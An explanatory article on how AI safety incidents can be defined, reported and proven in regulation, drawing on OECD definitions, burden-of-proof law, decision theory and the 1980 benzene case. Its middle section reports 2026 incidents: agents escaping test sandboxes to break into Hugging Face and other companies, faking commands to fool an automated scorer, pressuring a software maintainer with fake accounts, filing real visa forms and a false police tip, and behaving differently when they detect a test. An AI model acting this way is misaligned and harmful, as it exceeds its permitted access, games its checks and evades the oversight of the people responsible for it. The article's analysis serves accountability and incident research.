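# Defining and proving AI safety incidents in regulation

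## Thresholds, burdens of proof and reporting duties

An AI safety incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or could have. In 2026, for example, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For decades, the makers of medicines, cars, aircraft and nuclear reactors have had to tell an authority when certain things go wrong, and the authority can order changes, recall a product or impose a penalty. Such rules must specify how much harm or risk of harm is enough for them to apply, and which side has to prove it. Legislatures are now deciding the same questions for AI.

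### Reporting, investigating and acting

Three decisions follow an event, and each can require a different amount of evidence. The company decides whether it has to notify an authority. The reporting threshold is the set of facts or degree of suspicion that triggers this duty. The authority, or a separate body, decides whether to investigate. The authority also decides whether it may restrict or recall the product or penalise the company. The action threshold is what the authority must show before doing so.

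People often confuse the threshold for reporting an incident with the burden of proof for penalizing one. A developer may object that it had nothing to report because nobody had shown that its system caused any damage. That might be a good argument against a fine for the damage, but it is a poor one when the developer has a duty to report suspected incidents, since the purpose of the report is to let someone investigate whether the system was the cause.

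In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed requiring companies to report certain incidents and allowing other people to report the rest. An independent board would look for the root causes of significant incidents and recommend safety measures.

Timing is another reason to separate the reporting threshold from the burden of proof. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, suggest a phased duty for severe incidents, in which the company sends a first notice shortly after discovery and amends it as its investigation proceeds. A threshold that required a proven cause would prevent this early notice, because the company does not yet know the cause. Wei and Heim also find that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, since a company that expects a fine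 for what it reports has a reason not to report. Some laws respond with a safe harbour, which protects those who report from some penalties or from use of the report against them.

### Hazards, near misses and harm events

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published definitions that it hopes many countries will share. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, the OECD paper that contains them, start from whether harm has occurred. An AI incident, which may be one event or several, occurs when the way people develop or use an AI system, or a malfunction in it, "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of four kinds:

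- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard is nearly the same, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The paper's notes define both terms broadly. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, an organisation's financial loss counts as harm to property, and harm during development counts even if the system never reaches the public. A *serious* AI incident requires a more severe outcome, such as a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure.

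"Indirectly" covers events in which a person or another program comes between the AI system and the harm. "Plausibly" sets a low standard of evidence without a numerical threshold.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, while Wei and Heim class them as incidents. Wei and Heim's working definition is based on effects, so an incident is either a harm event, which caused real-world harm, or a near miss. They reserve "hazard" for a condition of the system, which becomes a "situation" once it meets an outside environment and can then produce an incident.

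Suppose a test environment has a faulty network setting. An AI agent finds it, reaches the internet and obtains a password for a stranger's server, but an engineer stops it before it logs in. Wei and Heim would classify the faulty setting as a hazard and the escape as a near miss, and therefore as an incident. The episode remains a hazard under the OECD's wording until it leads to a listed kind of harm.

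The choice of term matters once a law attaches a duty to it. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. Nobody has established such ratios for AI, but if they are at all similar, a law that required reports only of the OECD's "incidents" would miss most of the events a regulator could learn from. The wider sense of "incident" is also more useful for comparing laws, because each law covers some subset of the events it includes.

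The OECD leaves the threshold to national legislatures. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for reports, which countries can adapt to their own laws. According to Wei and Heim, by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, meaning models usable for many different tasks.

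### Burdens and standards of proof

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a result. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the schooling that a Maryland district had offered him. An administrative judge placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then held that the party seeking relief bears the burden unless there is reason to think Congress intended otherwise. It noted that Congress had applied the same rule to proceedings under the Administrative Procedure Act, which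 governs how federal agencies work. A U.S. agency seeking an order against an AI developer would therefore normally bear the burden, though the agency's own statute could shift it to the developer.

The Court added that very few cases end with the evidence perfectly balanced. Missing evidence is probably the more common problem, and the burden of production matters more in those cases. A legislature can also ease either burden with a presumption, which treats a fact as established unless the other side disproves it.

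A standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards. Ordinary civil disputes over money require a preponderance of the evidence, which splits the risk of error about equally between the parties. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which puts nearly all of that risk on society. "Clear and convincing" evidence lies between the two, and courts use it for matters such as fraud and deportation.

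The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives rough probabilities for the three standards: above 0.5 for preponderance, about 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and perhaps 0.95 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. These are philosophers' interpretations, and some courts decline to define reasonable doubt. Still, the standards differ in practice. O.J. Simpson was acquitted of murder in 1995 but later lost a civil suit over the same killings. Reporting duties can use weaker tests than any of the three, such as reasonable suspicion.

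*Addington* concerned a man whose mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence, because he stood to lose much more from a mistake than the state did. It declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The case depended partly on whether he would be dangerous, and the Court doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove that beyond a reasonable doubt. A standard the state could not meet would keep treatment from people who needed it. Proving how an AI model will behave in future presents a similar difficulty.

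### Choosing the threshold

Decision theory offers a way to pick the number. Let p be the probability that the harm is real. Acting when it is not real is a false alarm, which costs F. Failing to act when it is real is a miss, which costs M. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is the cheaper course when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and so

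**p > F / (F + M).**

Doctors know this as the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which compares the outcomes for sick and healthy patients, each with and without treatment. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the same formula with M as the benefit of treating the sick and F as the harm of treating the healthy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

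The medical version also shows that M is the loss that action would prevent, which can be much less than the total harm. A recall that comes after all the damage has happened prevents nothing, so M is zero however bad the damage was.

The costs below are invented, but they show how the same facts can justify one decision and not another.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Cost of a miss (M) | Act above |
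|---|---|---|---|
| Send a report | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Open an investigation | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Shut a system down | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Reporting a possible fault should require weaker evidence than shutting a system down. A needless report wastes some staff time, while a missing one may leave a dangerous fault in place. A needless shutdown hurts everyone who relies on the system. If the probability of harm is 3%, for example, the company should report and the authority should leave the system running.

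Of 100 reports that each only just clear the 1% threshold, therefore, about 99 will be false alarms, and a regulator should not count them as failures of the rule. But Wei and Heim warn against thresholds so low that reports of doubtful value overwhelm the system. In the formula, F increases with the number of reports, and the threshold should rise with it.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses this to criticise the common argument that high stakes call for a high standard. If both kinds of error become ten times worse, the threshold stays the same. For AI, a possible catastrophe lowers the threshold for a shutdown, but the serious harm of withdrawing a system that hospitals and power companies depend on raises it.

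The formula is less useful when nobody knows M. If F is 50 for a shutdown, the threshold is 50% when M is 50, 10% when M is 450 and 1% when M is 4,950. Experts whose estimates of the possible harm differ a hundredfold can therefore disagree about the shutdown even if they accept the same evidence and the same probability.

The probability may be just as hard to estimate, particularly for behaviour that no earlier model has shown. If analysts can say only that p lies between 0.1% and 5%, they cannot tell whether it exceeds a threshold of 1%, so the formula does not settle the decision. One response is to investigate, since either mistake is often worse than the burden of investigating. Another is to write the reporting threshold in observable facts, such as a death or unauthorised access to a computer. The legislature then weighs the consequences of each mistake in advance, and nobody has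 to estimate a probability at the time. However, a list of such facts will not cover incidents its drafters did not foresee.

Kaplow considers the medical analogy fairly close for rules that regulate future conduct but much weaker for liability, because the prospect of liability changes what people do beforehand. Making liability easier to prove can deter carelessness, but it can also discourage useful work. The formula F/(F + M) is therefore a better guide for deciding whether to order a shutdown than whether to impose a fine.

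### Evidence that the developer holds

None of these tests can work unless someone can see the evidence. AI developers hold much of it, including the logs of what an agent did, the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and the results of internal tests. A victim may see only an unexplained login. Wei and Heim observe that developers have been reluctant to share data about their models, and that firms in general may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear a court will use them.

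The developer is also the first to judge whether an event meets the reporting threshold. Wei and Heim point out that companies can more easily dodge a vague threshold. This is another reason to use observable triggers, which an outsider can check afterwards.

Moving the burden of production is one remedy. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) argues that, other things being equal, the burden should fall on the side that can produce the evidence more cheaply. In its model, the accuser should carry the burden only if the probability that the event occurred, times the accuser's cost of showing that it did, is lower than the probability that it did not occur, times the defendant's cost of showing that it did not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent broke a rule, and that searching the logs would cost a regulator 100 and the developer 5. The regulator's expected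 cost is 10 and the developer's is 4.5, so the developer should carry the burden. If it would instead cost the developer 20 to clear itself, its expected cost is 18 and the regulator should carry the burden. The second case is plausible because it can be hard to prove that a model did not do something.

A right to demand files does not remove the difference in cost, because, as Hay and Spier note, an outsider who does not know which files matter may have to search them all. They also show that if a defendant could easily have produced evidence that cleared it and did not, a court can draw an inference against it, however high the standard of proof. That inference relies on the defendant having the evidence and knowing what it contains, so it does not hold for a developer that produces nothing because it kept no logs.

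*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008) reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at how litigation affects conduct outside court. It finds that the incentive on the party whose conduct is in dispute is strongest when the other party bears the burden, and adds that existing law typically follows this pattern. This argument favours leaving the burden with the authority, whereas the argument from cost favours putting it on the developer, at least where the developer's records are good.

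A statute can address an imbalance in information without shifting the burden of proof. The parents in *Schaffer* argued that a party should not have to prove facts known mainly to its opponent. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that schools had a "natural advantage" in information, but it did not shift the burden, because Congress had already given parents the right to see the school's records and to obtain an independent evaluation of their child, in some cases at public expense. For AI, the equivalent measures would be duties to keep logs, powers to demand them and outside testing of the model. Where a statute provides none of these, the case for shifting the burden to the developer is much stronger.

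## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

In four incidents in 2026, AI agents acted on real computer systems whose owners had not agreed to take part in any test. One incident involved OpenAI agents, and the other three involved Anthropic's Claude models. All four began inside tests, so the organisations that ran the tests held most of the evidence.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

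In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test asks an agent to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards that could have hidden what the models were able to do, and it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents instead left notes for one another on a shared server and, from 8 July, reached the internet through it. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they worked their way into Hugging Face's production systems.

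OpenAI also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

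The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud and messaging accounts. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. The agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

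Hugging Face discovered the break-in first, when an automated system that screens its security logs flagged it. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but could not name the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, triggered by agent activity on its internal network that had played no part in the break-in. Two days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for the 19 July alert, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and told the public.

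Matching records connected the two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found among the agents' files. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used.

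Hugging Face had more trouble analysing its logs. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an openly available model on its own machines. It eventually recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs they had left on an outside computing service, according to its own timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

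OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, and published its technical report on 26 August. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

### Claude in three companies' systems

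OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had entered the systems of a real company in three different exercises. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment. For most of each run, Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

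The harm differed from company to company. At the first company, over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason.

The second victim was a security company that Claude Mythos 5 had never targeted. Claude had published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including the security company's malware scanner. Claude obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

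In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the application was real.

Anthropic discovered these incidents by reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs. It began the review on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so some of the activity had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

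Anthropic sent notices to Irregular and the three companies on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, while it was still trying to reach the third company. The evidence consisted of transcripts of the models' actions and written reasoning. Anthropic judged from these that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Outsiders could not check that judgement at the time because Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the companies. It promised to release one transcript and was arranging for METR to review all of them.

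### The visa applications

Anthropic's agents also filed 20 visa applications on the U.S. State Department's live website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. They filed them after practice environments failed to load, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that all 20 were incomplete and that the department had processed none of them when the filings came to light. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that agents also sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and tried to get into other government websites.

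The evidence again came from the developer's tests, which had recorded the filings. Anthropic reported the incidents itself, and the public learned of them on 9 October, about five months after the first application, from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test with internet access enabled and safeguards against hacking disabled. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

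Here a public body had run the test, so it did not depend on the developer for an account of what happened and could replay the scenario with changes. It described the replays in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the same model often classified such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it does not detect a test.

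Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had published an incident report by 26 August, when METR cited it.

### Identifying which agent acted

On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its restrictions removed or an openly available one. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and an unnamed "pre-release model". A week later OpenAI said the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. METR estimated that the prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. A reporting rule limited to models on the market would therefore not have covered most of the agents.

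Identifying which individual agent was responsible is even harder. One agent found 14 working credentials and posted them for the rest to use. OpenAI described another agent that objected, in its written reasoning, to running code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused, but went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access to an OpenAI server. Which agent was responsible may not matter much to a regulator, because all of the agents were OpenAI's. It matters more to an investigator, who has to know whether the root cause was one model's training, the instructions or the contact between agents.

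The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents did this to fool the automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read their transcripts. All the examples METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

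METR's three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR warned that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, Sol failed to make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious code change under an innocent description. METR saw no instance of Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

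Even the agents' motive for breaking in is uncertain. In its first announcement, OpenAI said the models broke in to get the test solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, since many already had their flags but thought the scorer might reject them.

METR's report is the best outside evidence about the attack, but OpenAI set the report's limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the seven questions with METR and could remove any information that was not public. It first supplied about 285 transcripts and added most of the rest only after METR pointed out the gaps. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. METR acknowledged that in some drafting decisions it considered the risk that developers would stop inviting outside investigators, but it stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming.

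### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI set out the earlier warnings in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
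| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared server | OpenAI rebuilt the server, told its manufacturer about the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents regained internet access within a day of the restart on 7 July. OpenAI conceded in its 26 August summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report of the same date has "could" instead of "should". The summary's wording would be much more useful to a regulator trying to prove negligence, because the report's wording means only that an earlier response was possible.

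The table also shows how hard it can be to date a company's knowledge of an incident. Responders had identified the message board by 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand its significance. If a law starts the reporting deadline when the company becomes aware of an incident, the start date depends on whose awareness counts and what they had to be aware of. Before 11 July, OpenAI could have known of a serious breach of its own systems, but not of the break-in at Hugging Face, which had not happened yet.

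OpenAI is the only detailed source for all of this. METR's remit covered neither the quality of OpenAI's response nor the events of May. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a different incident.

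### Counting similar events

Anthropic's three incidents came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. No other figure for the four cases has a clear denominator. The review covered only cybersecurity tests, so it could not show how often Claude had acted on real systems elsewhere. The first visa application dates from May, before the review, and the other 19 from August, after Anthropic had published its findings.

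The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic counted four runs against the same company as one incident, and did the same for the malicious package, although 15 systems ran it. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident or 700. The OECD's definition allows a series of events to be a single incident, which seems sensible here, but a regulator comparing companies would need them all to count the same way.

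The number of incidents OpenAI reported rose over the summer. On 28 July, OpenAI said that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but that agents had entered a few accounts during other tests. OpenAI added in its technical report that on 26 May agents in unrelated research had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models involved had been setting up several kinds of unauthorised message boards since at least May.

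On 4 September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective, a research team, reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not say when.

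Unlike most systems that an agent might enter, the wiki kept a public record of every edit. Two of the companies in Anthropic's review did not know that anything had happened, so the true number of cases may be higher than the number known. U.S. Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a letter asking about a staff member's remark, published in *Time*, on "related incidents" inside the company.

### Harm avoided by luck

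Safeguards prevented some of the potential harm. The software registry's security system automatically removed Claude's malicious package, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

Other outcomes are harder to credit to anyone. METR found that a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. METR does not know why. The attack then declined, partly because the agents had found little that helped them fool the scorer. On OpenAI's own network, agents replaced a trusted file with one they controlled. Any test that loaded the file would have run their code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test did. The visa applications were incomplete and the department had not yet processed them, so it is unclear whether an official would have caught a complete one.

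To prove that luck made the difference, an investigator has to show what would have happened otherwise. METR's remit did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances. In a later OpenAI experiment, models compromised outside systems over 100 times less often when they had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This suggests that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal, but it cannot establish how the July attack would have gone with them. The UK institute's replays are closer to what a regulator would need, because they repeat the original scenario and change one condition at a time.

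On the facts reported so far, the institute's test and the visa applications are near misses, apart from any police time spent on the false tip. A law that required reports only of actual harm might not have covered either, even though the institute's replays suggest that the model would attack again in the same situation.

### Voluntary disclosure

After the wiki episode, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents, as Gizmodo reported. On 16 September it published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework covers which examples OpenAI will report, how it decides on disclosure and what each report will include. No authority approved these criteria, and OpenAI applies them itself.

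OpenAI has also changed its internal rules. Its monitoring system now alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, with a target of 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In effect, they presume the alert is genuine. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued by default because nobody had shown a need to stop it. The new default makes sense because a needless pause in a test does little harm compared with a break-in at another company.

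Anthropic promised to monitor its test transcripts continuously and to check its suppliers more rigorously, and it encouraged other laboratories to review their own tests. It revised its evaluation process again after the visa applications. Its July review is a good argument for voluntary disclosure, because three companies would probably not have learned of the break-ins without it. But Anthropic began that review only after OpenAI's public disclosure, which came five days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

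## Workplace chemicals and proof of significant risk

No authority ordered the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made after the 2026 incidents. An authority that wanted to impose such changes would first have to show that the risk justified them. In a 1980 case about benzene, the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much risk an agency must show and how strong its proof must be.

### The cut from 10 parts per million to 1

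Benzene is an industrial solvent and an ingredient of petrol. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces, limited exposure to 10 parts per million (ppm) of air, averaged over eight hours. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm. By then studies had linked high exposures to leukaemia, but the health effects of exposure at 10 ppm and below were disputed.

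Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, describes how thin the evidence at those levels was. Dow Chemical's study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be normal, and the three men had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. But they had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures. OSHA called the study consistent with a risk but did not claim that it proved one at 10 ppm.

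Once OSHA had established that a substance causes cancer, it instead presumed that no exposure was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. It therefore asked the public whether 1 ppm was feasible, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. Industry had no realistic way to rebut the presumption, because people differ so much in susceptibility that even industry's own witnesses agreed that only zero exposure would protect every worker with certainty.

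OSHA expected the new benzene limit to cost $266 million in equipment, up to $205 million in first-year operating expenses and $34 million a year after that. The limit would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected that figure, partly because the exposure data were poor and partly because it believed the law required the most protective feasible limit regardless of the number of deaths.

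### More likely than not

The Supreme Court struck down the 1 ppm limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which had the most support among the winning justices but not a majority of the Court. The Occupational Safety and Health Act allows standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since driving a car carries risk but few people call it unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk, and that a change in practices would reduce it, before setting any permanent standard.

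OSHA also had the burden of proving, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not" to pose a significant risk. Stevens noted that Congress had shifted the burden to the manufacturer for pesticides. Because it had not done so here, he inferred that the usual rule applied. He also feared the consequences of OSHA's presumption, because a government list of suspected workplace carcinogens already had 2,415 entries.

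"More likely than not" applies to the claim that the risk is significant, not to the chance that a worker will fall ill. Suppose one death per 1,000 workers counts as a significant risk. OSHA meets the test if it believes there is a 60% chance that the true figure is 2 in 1,000 and a 40% chance that it is zero. It fails the test if it believes there is a 40% chance of 10 in 1,000 and a 60% chance of zero, even though the expected number of deaths is more than three times as high (4 per 1,000 workers against 1.2). The F/(F + M) rule would treat these cases differently because it lowers the required probability as the harm grows.

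Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens accepted that choosing a threshold between them is largely a matter of policy.

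Industry's own estimate of two deaths every six years comes close to the higher figure. At that rate, 15 of 30,000 workers would die over a 45-year working life, or one in 2,000, if the workforce stays the same. OSHA could perhaps have accepted the estimate and called that risk significant, but it lost because it never made such a finding.

The plurality also left an agency considerable room to deal with uncertainty. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or come close to scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers, as long as reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions. It could also require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, to learn whether a limit of 5 ppm, for example, should be lowered. These allowances make the burden much lighter than "more likely than not" suggests, because a cautious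 assumption can raise the estimated risk above the threshold for significant risk.

Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion on the burden of proof. Justice Powell agreed that OSHA had failed to prove a significant risk but would also have required a reasonable relation between costs and benefits, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst.* Justice Rehnquist thought that Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to the agency. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust without requiring it to weigh costs against benefits.

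### The dissent

Four justices dissented, while three supported the passage on the burden of proof. Justice Marshall, writing for the dissenters, started from a different clause of the Act, which requires OSHA to choose the standard that best ensures, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". Congress had considered how strict this requirement should be and had added feasibility as the limit. Marshall saw no reason to let a general definition elsewhere in the Act add a second limit.

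He also argued that nobody could expect direct data on exposures between 1 and 10 ppm for years, because leukaemia can appear anywhere from two to more than 20 years after exposure, few employers had measured benzene in the past, and the 10 ppm limit was recent. The industry witness had called his own figures "slightly better than a guess". In his view, an agency that had to produce a number would either do nothing or present guesswork as knowledge, and workers would bear the risk in the meantime.

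Stevens replied that OSHA had not tried to estimate the risk because it thought only absolute safety was acceptable. This reply is fair for the 1978 rule but less convincing for a hazard that nobody can quantify. The plurality's tolerance for cautious assumptions reduces that difficulty. Marshall conceded that the Court might accept the same limit if OSHA reviewed the same evidence and called the risk significant.

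### The 1987 rule and its successors

*Benzene and leukemia* (1987) provided the dose-response curve that OSHA had lacked. It estimated each worker's cumulative exposure in ppm-years, the concentration multiplied by the years of work. Leukaemia deaths were 1.09 times the expected number below 40 ppm-years, 3.2 times between 40 and 199, and 66 times in the most exposed group. A 45-year career at 10 ppm adds up to 450 ppm-years, which falls in that top group, while the same career at 1 ppm adds up to 45. The estimates are rough. For the workers as a whole, the plausible range was 1.5 to 6.4 times the expected deaths.

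OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) restored the 1 ppm limit from 10 December of that year and added a short-term limit of 5 ppm. The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) reports that OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, ten times the risk in the plurality's example, and that OSHA set the limit no lower because of feasibility. If risk is proportional to exposure, the old limit of 10 ppm would have meant about 100 deaths per 1,000.

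Stevens was right that OSHA could estimate the risk, but waiting for the estimate left workers exposed, as Marshall had warned. During the nine-year delay, about 9,600 people worked at levels between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 worked above 10 ppm, according to *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*.

OSHA has since treated a risk of one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career as clearly significant, but it does not regard that level as a minimum. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) notes that the agency once suggested a risk near six in a million could be significant.

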